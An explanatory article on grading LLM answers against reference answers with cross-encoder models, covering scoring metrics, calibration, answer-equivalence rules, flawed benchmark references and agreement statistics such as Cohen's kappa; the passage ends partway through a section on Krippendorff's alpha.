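# Grading LLM answers against reference answers with cross-encoder models, and how the grades compare with expert judgment

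## What is a cross-encoder grader, and how does it produce a grade?

Reference-based grading means marking an answer by comparing it with one that people already accept as correct. The grader takes a question, a reference answer that a person wrote or approved, and a candidate answer, which today usually comes from a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. It then marks the candidate correct or incorrect. Anyone who tests LLMs needs many of these verdicts, because a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is usually the share of its answers that a grader accepted.

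A cross-encoder grader is a small language model used to grade answers automatically. It takes the LLM's answer and the reference answer joined as a single input and returns one number. A cut-off then turns that number into "correct" or "incorrect".

A cross-encoder grader is one of several ways to grade an answer against a reference. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. String rules check whether the two answers share characters or words. Similarity models are neural networks trained to rate how alike two sentences are, not whether an answer is right. Trained answer graders may have the same internal design, but they learned from answers already marked correct or incorrect. LLM judges are generative models that follow a written instruction. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), for example, instructs its LLM judge to decide whether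 the candidate's final answer means the same as the reference with respect to the question, and to end with "True" or "False". A cross-encoder can be either a similarity model or a trained answer grader. The two look identical from outside, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about how well cross-encoders grade.

### What string rules measure

Research on question answering has long relied on two string scores. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, define both. Let $A$ be the set of reference answers to a question and $c$ the candidate. Exact match is 1 if $c \in A$ and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It splits each answer into tokens (words or pieces of words) with a function $t$ and counts the overlap:

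$$F_1(c, A) = \max_{a \in A} \frac{2\,|t(a) \cap t(c)|}{|t(a)| + |t(c)|}$$

This score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the candidate's tokens that also occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the candidate). In one of their examples, the question asks what, besides many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain". One token overlaps, so the score is $2 \cdot 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67$, which is fairly high for an answer that omits the key word "infrequent".

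In practice, evaluators clean the strings before comparing them. The scoring rules in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark built on Wikipedia passages, ignore punctuation and articles and keep the best score over several references. When *SQuAD* graded one human answer against the others under these rules, people still scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". In *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering benchmark, human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference had "zero".

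Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, give an example where both rules fail. The question asks for the estimated number of plant species in the Amazon region. The reference is "40,000" and the candidate is "tens of thousands". Exact match is 0 because the strings differ, and F1 is 0 because they share no tokens. Their proposed cross-encoder gives the pair 0.55. The human score is 0.50, which presumably stands for the middle of their three classes, where the answers are similar in meaning but one is less detailed.

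This example shows what string rules cannot detect, but it is not evidence of accuracy, because it is a single case picked by the people proposing the metric. The score of 0.55 must also still be turned into a verdict, and whether "tens of thousands" is acceptable depends on whether the person asking wanted the specific figure or only a rough order of magnitude.

### From joined text to a single number

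In *Poly-encoders*, Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) give the clearest description of how a cross-encoder works. They built cross-encoders to choose the next line in a dialogue and to find the article a sentence came from, but the same steps produce a grade.

A cross-encoder grader first joins the texts into one sequence. Bulian and colleagues put a start marker first, then the candidate, the reference and the question, with a separator marker after each. Risch and colleagues join only the two answers. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding three learned vectors for the token itself, its position in the sequence and the text it belongs to. Many of these graders are built on BERT-base, Google's 2018 model, in which each vector has 768 entries.

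The grade depends on which texts are joined in the input. Bulian and colleagues trained three versions of their grader with different inputs. The version given only the two answers matched human ratings 89.27% of the time, and adding the question raised that to 90.70%. For example, "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are interchangeable only if the question has already asked about types of teachers. Adding the source passage as well lowered accuracy to 89.53%. They suspect that too few training examples needed the passage for the model to learn to use it, and that its length mostly added irrelevant text. The effect of including the question depends on the task. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left it out, their grader fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on questions about a passage but lost nothing on mathematics.

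Next comes attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer, the neural-network design that BERT and LLMs share. Each layer replaces every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the input. From each token's current vector the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ places on token $j$, and the resulting mixture, are

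$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. BERT-base computes twelve such mixtures in parallel in each of its twelve layers. Because the texts share one input, the sums run over all of them. The vector for "thousands" in the candidate can draw on "40,000" in the reference from the first layer onwards, and the other way round. Nobody programs the comparison. Training adjusts the weights until the useful connections get the attention.

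After the last layer the model holds one vector per token. The grader keeps only the first, the one at the start marker, which has had twelve layers in which to collect information from everything else. A linear layer multiplies the entries of this pooled vector by learned weights and adds up the results, giving a single number $z$, the logit. The logit can take any value, so a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

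$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 0.2 gives 0.55, and a logit of 3 gives 0.95.

The order of the two texts in a joined input can affect the score. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) reports that the cross-encoder of Risch and colleagues scored "11" and "eleven" at 0.09 with "11" first, but at 0.89 with "eleven" first. The architecture doesn't guarantee the same score for both orders, because a token's position is part of its input vector. Some sensitivity to order is desirable in a grader, since the reference and the candidate play different roles, but a difference this large between synonyms is an error.

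### What the number stands for

The architecture leaves the meaning of the score open, and the training data settle it. Two kinds of target are in use.

Similarity models learn from graded ratings. The standard source is the STS benchmark (for "semantic textual similarity"), which Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, assembled from several years of a research competition. It contains 8,628 pairs of English sentences from captions, news and forums, each with a rating from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning). For the pairs new in 2017, the rating is the average of five crowd workers' judgments. A usual loss for such a target, meaning the quantity that training drives down, is the mean squared error between the model's score $\hat{s}_i$ and the human rating $s_i$:

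$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2$$

This teaches a model to rate how close two texts are in meaning, which is an imperfect measure of whether an answer is correct. The scale's own example of a 2, "not equivalent, but share some details", is "They flew out of the nest in groups" against "They flew into the nest together". If one is the right answer to what the birds did, the other is wrong, yet the pair gets 2 out of 5 because most of the content matches. A rating of 3 is a bigger problem for grading, because it means that some important information differs or is missing, but dividing it by five to fit a 0-to-1 output gives 0.6, which passes a cut-off of 0.5.

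The score also does not show how two sentences differ. A low-to-middling score could come from a reversed claim or from a harmless omission. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017), a work on multilingual language processing, goes slightly too far in stating that a simple similarity score does not take negation into account, since Cer and colleagues intend the scale to be stricter than relatedness, by which "night" and "day" are close. Most importantly, the raters compared two sentences without a question, so training on their ratings does not teach a model to identify which detail a question asks for.

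Trained answer graders learn from binary labels instead: $y = 1$ if the candidate is correct and $y = 0$ if it is not. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

which punishes confident mistakes hardest. If the answer is correct and the grader outputs 0.9, the example adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it outputs 0.1, the example adds 2.3. Under this target the two birds'-nest sentences can sit at opposite ends of the scale, provided that the question asks about direction and the training set has enough pairs of that kind.

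Bulian and colleagues trained their grader on 9,090 human ratings, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained theirs on about a million labels produced by an LLM. Binary labels lose information, because an imprecise answer such as "tens of thousands" has to count as either right or wrong. The grader will learn whichever rule the labellers followed.

### Setting the cut-off

An evaluator turns a score into a verdict by picking a threshold $\tau$ and accepting every candidate answer whose score is at least $\tau$. The rule works for any score, and *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) applies it to BERTScore, a similarity measure described below. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones.

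A threshold of 0.5 is the natural choice for a trained answer grader, because training pushes the scores of correct answers towards 1 and those of incorrect answers towards 0. For other scores, 0.5 has no such meaning. Bulian and colleagues tried both a fixed threshold of 0.5 and one tuned on their training data. On the test set, tuning raised their grader's accuracy only from 89.66% to 89.84%. Token F1 rose from 75.95% to 82.93%, so its poor result at 0.5 was partly due to the threshold. BERTScore rose only from 70.27% to 70.87%, which suggests that it gives right and wrong answers similar scores that no threshold can separate well.

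Some uses need more than a verdict. An evaluator might want to send doubtful cases to a person, and then it matters whether a 0.8 means what it appears to mean. A grader is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives about 0.8, about 80% are in fact correct. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. The standard repair is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced for this purpose. It divides every logit by one constant $T$, the temperature, before the sigmoid:

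$$p_T = \sigma(z / T)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that $T = 1.75$ made their grader's probabilities match its accuracy almost exactly. At that setting, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.84.

The evaluator chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled answers not used in training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is an easy problem, with a single best value as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the set. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero, and every score goes to 0 or 1. This can happen by luck on a small set, and adjusting the temperature then makes the model's overconfidence worse. They mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one safeguard.

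Temperature scaling doesn't change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing a logit by a positive number never changes its sign. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only method with this property among a broad family of linear corrections. At other thresholds, verdicts can change. If an evaluator accepts only answers that score at least 0.8, an answer needs a logit of 1.39 before scaling. After scaling with $T = 1.75$, it needs a raw logit of 2.43, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.92. Answers with raw scores between 0.80 and 0.92 were accepted before scaling but are now rejected. An evaluator who rescales the scores therefore has to reconsider the threshold too.

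### The limit on length

BERT has learned position vectors for only 512 tokens, so the question, the reference, the candidate and the markers must all fit within that limit. Short answers like "40,000" and "tens of thousands" fit easily, but LLM answers can be too long. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues let their models write up to 2,048 tokens per answer, including reasoning, and asked for the final answer at the end. Software that cut off the end of an answer that was too long would remove the final answer, which is the part that needs grading.

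The solution is an encoder with a longer window. Newer encoders such as ModernBERT and EuroBERT accept up to 8,192 tokens, and BERT-as-a-Judge is built on EuroBERT. Longer inputs take more computation because full attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

### Two ways of comparing texts separately

A bi-encoder puts each text through the model on its own. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, average the output vectors of all the tokens in a text to get one vector for the whole. With $u$ for the reference and $v$ for the candidate, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

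$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Since $u$ does not depend on the candidate, an evaluator can compute it once, store it and reuse it. This makes the bi-encoder much faster for search. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder needs 49,995,000 passes, one for each possible pair, and Reimers and Gurevych put the time at about 65 hours on one graphics processor. The bi-encoder needs 10,000 passes, which take about 5 seconds, and computing the cosines takes another 0.01 seconds.

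Those figures are a poor guide to how long grading takes, because a grader compares each candidate only with its own reference. Grading 10,000 answers therefore needs 10,000 cross-encoder passes, which would take under a minute for texts of similar length at the speed implied by those 65 hours. Risch and colleagues estimate that stored reference vectors can almost halve the running time of an evaluation when several systems answer the same questions.

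In exchange, the bi-encoder has to compress each text into one vector with no information about the other text. The resulting loss of accuracy varies. On the STS benchmark, Reimers and Gurevych measured how closely each design's ranking of sentence pairs matched the human ratings, using a rank correlation on which 100 is perfect agreement. When they trained BERT-base only on the benchmark's own training pairs, the two designs scored about the same, with 84.30 for the cross-encoder and 84.67 for the bi-encoder. Training first on a large collection of sentence pairs labelled for logical entailment raised the cross-encoder to 88.33 but the bi-encoder only to 85.35. The gap was wider on a harder task, judging whether two arguments from online debates make the same point for the same reason. On a debate topic absent from training, the cross-encoder scored 57.23 and the bi-encoder 50.65. Reimers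 and Gurevych attribute this gap to attention, which lets the cross-encoder compare the two texts word by word, while the bi-encoder must give an unfamiliar argument a suitable vector before any comparison.

BERTScore, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, keeps the separate processing but skips the compression. It is best understood as token F1 with soft matches. BERT, or a similar model, gives each token a vector that reflects the sentence around it. For each reference token, the method finds the candidate token with the highest cosine, and averages these best matches into a recall. The same operation in the other direction gives a precision, and the two combine as they do in token F1. If the reference has $m$ tokens, the candidate has $n$, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$, then

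$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An optional weighting makes rare words count for more than common ones. The soft matches are meant to give credit for paraphrases. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", older word-overlap scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because they count shared words without measuring how close "foreign" and "imported" are in meaning.

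Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure a baseline $b$, the average score of a million randomly paired sentences, and report $(R - b)/(1 - b)$ in place of $R$, with the same correction for $P$ and $F$. If the baseline were 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.33. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of answers, but a threshold chosen on one scale doesn't work on the other.

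Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus give an example with the score from each metric. The question is whether the NFL or the Premier League makes more money, the reference answer is "National Football League", and the candidate answer is "the NFL". Human annotators marked the candidate definitely correct. Exact match and token F1 both give it 0. BERTScore gives 0.43 with a general-purpose model and 0.44 with one trained for similarity, the bi-encoder gives 0.50, and the cross-encoder gives 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, the answer passes easily with the cross-encoder, barely passes with the bi-encoder, and fails with BERTScore.

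A study from August 2026 gives reason to be cautious about concluding that joint processing is simply better than separate processing. In *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026) used the responses of 502 German-speaking people to two personality questionnaires to examine whether items with similar wording also draw correlated responses. They tested twelve ready-made cross-encoders on the German items and on English versions of them. For three of the twelve, they also found a bi-encoder built on the same base model. The table shows how much of the variation in correlation strength each model's similarity scores explained ($R^2$, where 1 would be all of it).

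| Base model | Items | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | German | 0.004 | 0.277 |
| MiniLM-L6 | English | 0.009 | 0.490 |
| ModernBERT | German | 0.270 | 0.028 |
| ModernBERT | English | 0.276 | 0.414 |
| RoBERTa | German | 0.277 | 0.290 |
| RoBERTa | English | 0.285 | 0.123 |

The cross-encoder does clearly better in two of the six rows, clearly worse in three and about the same in one. With ModernBERT, whether the cross-encoder does better depends on the language of the items.

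This comparison tested how well models explained a pattern in one sample's questionnaire responses, not how well they grade answers, and none of the models had been trained on such items. It also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since two models with the same base can differ in their later training. The MiniLM-L6 cross-encoder that explained almost nothing had been trained to rank English web passages for search queries. A related MiniLM cross-encoder, trained for search in both English and German, reached 0.308 on the German items, so the choice of training data can matter at least as much as whether a model processes two texts together or separately.

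Kainz and colleagues suggest that processing two texts together helps mainly when the texts are unequal, such as a short query and a long passage, and that questionnaire items are too short and too alike to benefit. If they are right, the advantage should be smallest for pairs like "40,000" and "tens of thousands", and larger when a grader has to find a three-word reference in a page of LLM reasoning.

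## What counts as a correct answer, and who decides?

A trained answer grader learns whichever rule its labellers followed, so its grades depend on what they meant by "correct". They may have meant that the candidate answer is similar to the reference, that it could replace the reference, or that it is true. Most answers meet all three criteria or none, so the criteria are easy to confuse.

They differ on a question in *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024). The question is when the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, won the NBA championship, and the reference answer is "2015, 2017". Of the three candidate answers compared in the table, the first two are hypothetical and the third comes from Li and colleagues.

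| Candidate | Token F1 | Can it replace the reference? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2015, 2016" | 0.50 | No | No, the team lost the 2016 final |
| "They won in 2015 and again in 2017" | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| "2022" | 0 | No | Yes |

The false candidate overlaps most with the reference, and one of the true candidates doesn't overlap with it at all. A model that perfectly detected whether a candidate could replace the reference would still reject "2022", because that answer leaves out both years in the reference. It would also accept a false answer if the reference contained the same mistake, for example if someone had mistyped the reference as "2015, 2016".

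An evaluator can train a cross-encoder to judge, from the texts in its input, whether two answers are similar or whether one could replace the other. Judging whether an answer is true is harder, because that can depend on facts that are not in those texts.

### When one answer can replace another

Bulian and colleagues call the replacement relation "answer equivalence" and define it formally. Let $q$ be a question, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two answers that occur in a context $c$, such as a Wikipedia passage. Then $a_2$ is a good answer in place of $a_1$ if it meets two conditions, both judged in the light of $q$ and $c$:

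1. $a_2$ has all the relevant information in $a_1$, and possibly more.
2. $a_2$ adds nothing misleading to $a_1$, and no excess of superfluous detail.

The name "equivalence" is slightly misleading, since a mathematical equivalence holds in both directions and this relation doesn't have to. One of their questions asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference answer is just "location", while the candidate is "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". The candidate can replace the reference because it adds the explanation. If the two were swapped, the candidate would lack that explanation and fail the first condition. Token F1 is 0.14 in both directions. Making their own grader symmetric lowered its accuracy on the test set by about five percentage points.

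The relation also depends on the question, as with "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers". In another example, the question is how people commonly believe NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems, are related. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the candidate is "P is not equal to NP", with a token F1 of 0.84. Most computer scientists believe both statements, and the candidate follows logically from the reference. The candidate is still wrong because the question is about NP and co-NP, not P and NP.

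Judging an answer occasionally requires reading the passage as well. When the question is who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, a reader could accept "Queen Bees" for "women" only after seeing that Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor. Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 random examples and found that only about 2–3% needed a closer look at the passage.

To collect human judgments, they showed raters a question from *SQuAD*, the passage, the reference (as the "first answer") and the candidate (as the "second answer"). The raters then answered up to four yes/no questions:

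1. Is the second answer completely different?
2. Would someone asking this question learn at least as much from the second answer as from the first, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does the second answer remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

A "yes" to question 1 or question 2 ended the rating. A candidate counted as equivalent only if the rater answered "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. The last two questions only recorded what was wrong with candidates that got "no" on both. Bulian and colleagues lengthened question 2 because a shorter version, which asked only whether one answer could be used in place of the other, had confused people. They also left the word "equivalence" out of the instructions, since raters might interpret it in different ways.

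The raters mostly agreed with each other under this protocol. Two ratings picked at random for the same example matched 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.84. The raters judged 55% of the pairs to be equivalent, although the set contained no exact matches.

That level of agreement comes from an easy setting, in which the answers were short extracts from a passage that the raters could read. The passage supported any detail a candidate answer added, but an LLM that answers from memory has no such support. Bulian and colleagues warn that such a model may add a false middle name or a more precise but false date, and in a small experiment their grader generally accepted these more specific answers. Whether an answer is correct can also depend on when it is given. For example, "4 months ago" could replace "February 2022" as the date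 of the last Olympics only in June 2022.

### Rules from quiz competitions

Quiz organizers have had to settle these matters for decades because contestants complain about inconsistent rulings, so Li and colleagues started from existing quiz rules. They drew mainly on the rules of National Academic Quiz Tournaments (NAQT), an American company that writes questions for school and open competitions, and of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They examined 200 answers on which human raters and the grader of Bulian and colleagues disagreed, and looked for the quiz rules that explained the disagreements. They dropped rules that apply only to spoken answers, such as those on pronunciation.

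The result was seven rules. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, illustrates them with the examples below. In each pair, the reference answer comes before the arrow and the candidate answer after it.

| Rule | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Widely known aliases are acceptable | "Kate Mulgrew" → "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" | "DMV" → "Department of Mobile Vehicles" |
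| 2. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question invites an approximation | "Sep 2, 1945" → "1945" | "16-20 feet" → "18 feet" |
| 3. Less detail is acceptable if the essentials remain | "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" → "Alexander Fleming" | "The Late Late Show with James Corden" → "The Late Show" |
| 4. More detail is acceptable if it contradicts nothing | "2009" → "August 3, 2009" | "beetle" → "beetle and Formicidae" (ants) |
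| 5. Meaning counts, and shared words are not enough | "Solar radiation from sun" → "Solar energy from sun" | "group A" → "group B" |
| 6. Irrelevant or inaccurate answers are wrong | (none) | "first Super Bowl" → "formation of the Premier League" |
| 7. A right answer missing from the reference list is still right | "2015, 2017" → "2022" | (none) |

Whether an answer can omit the day and month depends on the wording of the question. "1945" does not breach rule 2, because the question asks in what *year* the Second World War ended. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues reject "2021" as a match for "Jan 20, 2021", because the question asks *when* Joe Biden became president.

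Rules 1 to 6 roughly spell out answer equivalence, while rule 7 goes further and covers whether an answer is true. Li and colleagues report that rule 7 never came up in their test sets and take this as a sign that it isn't useful. This is weak evidence, because they assigned the rules with a simple classifier based on word statistics, which can't check facts such as the Warriors' win in 2022.

Annotators still disagree when they have written rules. Li and colleagues showed their rules to crowd workers, and two workers judged each of 6,626 answers. They disagreed on 801 (12.1%), for an alpha of 0.75, and the researchers settled those cases themselves. Bulian and colleagues had a higher alpha of 0.84, but Li and colleagues used different question sets and answers from generative models, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the rules helped. The researchers were not fully consistent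 either. Their instructions for an LLM judge give the "solar energy" answer as an example of an incorrect answer, and "2016" as a correct answer to the question about the Warriors.

The original quiz rules give more guidance than a bare reference string. Under NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* (2025), question writers underline the part of an answer that a player must give. They also mark whether an alternative is fully equivalent or acceptable only because of the question's wording. Besides ruling an answer correct or incorrect, a moderator can ask for more, an option that a grader trained on binary labels doesn't have. For example, a player who answers "Harrison" for "William Henry Harrison" is correct but imprecise and gets a chance to add the first name.

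Some quiz conventions would be odd in other settings. NAQT rejects 6/10 when the answer is 3/5, because players must simplify fractions. Someone testing whether an LLM can do physics would have little reason to be so strict.

### Rulings that experts reversed

Even experienced quiz judges can misjudge an answer at first. Li and colleagues collected 504 difficult *Jeopardy!* answers from J! Archive, a fan website that records the show's questions and rulings. Half of the answers were ultimately ruled correct, many of them after a panel overturned the host's initial rejection.

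In one case the clue describes a type of fiber-optic instrument that a surgeon might use to look inside you. The reference is "laparoscope", and the contestant said "endoscope". The host ruled this incorrect, but the show later reversed the ruling. A laparoscope is an endoscope for the abdomen and pelvis, so the contestant's answer was broader than the reference, but it still fit the clue, which mentions no particular part of the body. A judge needs both facts to see that the answer is acceptable, and the word "laparoscope" alone supplies neither. Li and colleagues file the case under aliases and extra detail, although "endoscope" is less detailed than the reference, which suggests that the rules are harder to apply than to write.

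Another clue asks for the capital on which the anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote a 19th-century entry. The reference is "Moscow", the contestant said "Saint Petersburg", and the panel again overruled the host. Li and colleagues explain that Saint Petersburg was the Russian capital until 1918 and that Kropotkin lived from 1842 to 1921. Since Saint Petersburg, not Moscow, was the capital in the 19th century, on one reading the contestant's answer fits the clue better than the reference does. A careful judge would also check that Kropotkin wrote about the city. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* published an article of his on Saint Petersburg, but the best-known version dates from 1910, which is too late for the clue.

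Sometimes the question is ambiguous. A clue about the third-largest planet had "Neptune" as its reference, and the panel eventually accepted "Uranus" too. Uranus is wider than Neptune but has less mass.

The show also changes some rulings from correct to incorrect. For a quotation about having seen the promised land, the reference was "Martin Luther King", and a contestant named him but added that the words came from his "dream" speech. The host accepted the answer, but the show later ruled it incorrect because the line comes from a different speech. The contestant's answer contains the whole reference, and only someone who knows the speeches can tell that the added detail is false.

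Li and colleagues examined 45 of the *Jeopardy!* answers on which all seven automatic graders they tested disagreed with the experts. They concluded that the main obstacles were commonsense reasoning and fact-checking.

### Incomplete and wrong references

References can be incomplete in two ways, and a better grader can make up for only one of them, which is when the list of accepted answers lacks another way of writing the same answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), strict scoring rejected answers such as "115 students" because the list contained only the number. An AI reviewer found that 6 of 12 answers marked wrong in one test run were of this kind. A grader that recognizes equivalent answers should accept all of these.

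At other times the list lacks a different right answer, such as "2022" for the Warriors, and a grader can't fix this by understanding the reference better. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often this happens in EVOUNA, the collection of graded answers from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. EVOUNA's labels record whether each answer agrees with the references. Two people looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the references. From these checks, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks incorrect are correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are incorrect. A grader that agreed perfectly with EVOUNA's labels would make all of these mistakes.

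Looking up facts doesn't settle every disagreement. The two annotators disagreed on 44 of the 400 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. The sample was harder than average, though, because Feng and colleagues included every answer on which their grader disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges.

They also tested whether graders inherit the gaps in the references, using 26 answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect but that their annotators found correct. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges that also received facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. A cross-encoder that sees only the question and the two answers also lacks these facts, and because it is a much smaller model, it probably has less knowledge of its own.

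Most of the errors are correct answers marked wrong. When an LLM judge compared 624 answers with their references, it wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. An evaluator with limited expert time should therefore spend most of it on the rejected answers.

That advice assumes that the references are correct, but some are wrong. Many benchmarks generate their references with a program, so a bug in the program can produce wrong references. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax benchmark whose program ignored an instruction that a certain amount may not fall below zero. Restoring that rule changed 27 of 300 reference answers. Until then, an LLM that followed the instructions on those questions would have disagreed with the reference. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports that an LLM labeller judged 10.5% of the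 reference answers wrong on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases. That figure is only as reliable as the labeller, but one of the faults described is clear, because the formula contradicts the hint supplied with the question.

Revising a benchmark once may not remove all of its invalid questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found more invalid questions in two mathematics benchmarks that other researchers had already systematically revised.

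*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. Physicists reviewed a leading LLM's apparent errors on six benchmarks and assigned each a single cause. Of 308 cases, 194 were *benchmark errors*, in which the question or reference answer was defective. Another 95 were *grader errors*, in which both were sound but the grader rejected a correct answer. The remaining 19 were *model errors*.

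In a problem about the tension in a rope around some balls of weight $P$, the reference answer was $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$. The model answered $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$, which is the same quantity, but the benchmark's rule-based grader gave it zero. A question from another set was itself flawed because it asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so no single reference could be right.

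These proportions don't apply to physics questions in general, because on four of the six benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and bad references are more common among those. For the other two, the number of grader errors is unknown. Even so, on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, at least 86 of 202 questions were defective. A better grader could have corrected the 95 grader errors, but the 194 benchmark errors needed a physicist to repair or discard the question.

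## How is agreement with expert graders measured?

A grader can mistakenly reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and a single agreement figure may not show which kind of mistake the grader makes. An invented example shows how the usual measures work. Experts grade 200 candidate answers and find 150 correct and 50 wrong. A cross-encoder grader with a fixed threshold then grades the same answers.

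| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say correct | 141 | 9 | 150 |
| Experts say wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 161 | 39 | 200 |

### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict, here $(141 + 30)/200 = 85.5\%$. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, $141/150 = 94\%$. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, $30/50 = 60\%$. The grader therefore accepts 40% of the wrong answers, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. The grader also overstates the benchmark score of the LLM that wrote the answers, giving 80.5% (161 of 200) instead of 75%, although an evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct for this.

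Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. A "grader" that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with the experts on all 150 correct answers and score 75%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their own acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.855, and $p_e$ is the chance agreement. The experts accept 75% of the answers and the grader accepts 80.5%, so by chance both would accept $0.75 \times 0.805 = 0.604$ of them and both would reject $0.25 \times 0.195 = 0.049$. That makes $p_e = 0.6525$ and

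$$\kappa = \frac{0.855 - 0.6525}{1 - 0.6525} \approx 0.58$$

For the grader that accepts everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.75, so kappa is 0.

Kappa has a drawback too, because it depends on the share of answers that are correct. The next table keeps the grader's sensitivity at 94% and its specificity at 60%, and changes only that share.

| Correct answers in the set | Grader's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Grader's kappa |
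|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.3% | 95% | 0.40 |
| 75% | 85.5% | 75% | 0.58 |
| 25% | 68.5% | 25% | 0.39 |

The same grader has its highest accuracy when nearly all the answers are correct, even though accepting every answer would then be more accurate. Its kappa is highest in the middle row. A kappa from a test of a strong LLM therefore can't be compared directly with one from a test of a weak LLM. Sensitivity and specificity can be, as long as the answers in both sets are equally hard to grade.

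Researchers often describe kappa values with bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". By these bands, the grader's agreement is moderate in the middle row and fair in the other two, although the grader behaves the same way in all three. The bands are a convention and don't show whether a grader is good enough for a given job.

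### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha, which the previous section used for agreement between raters, starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

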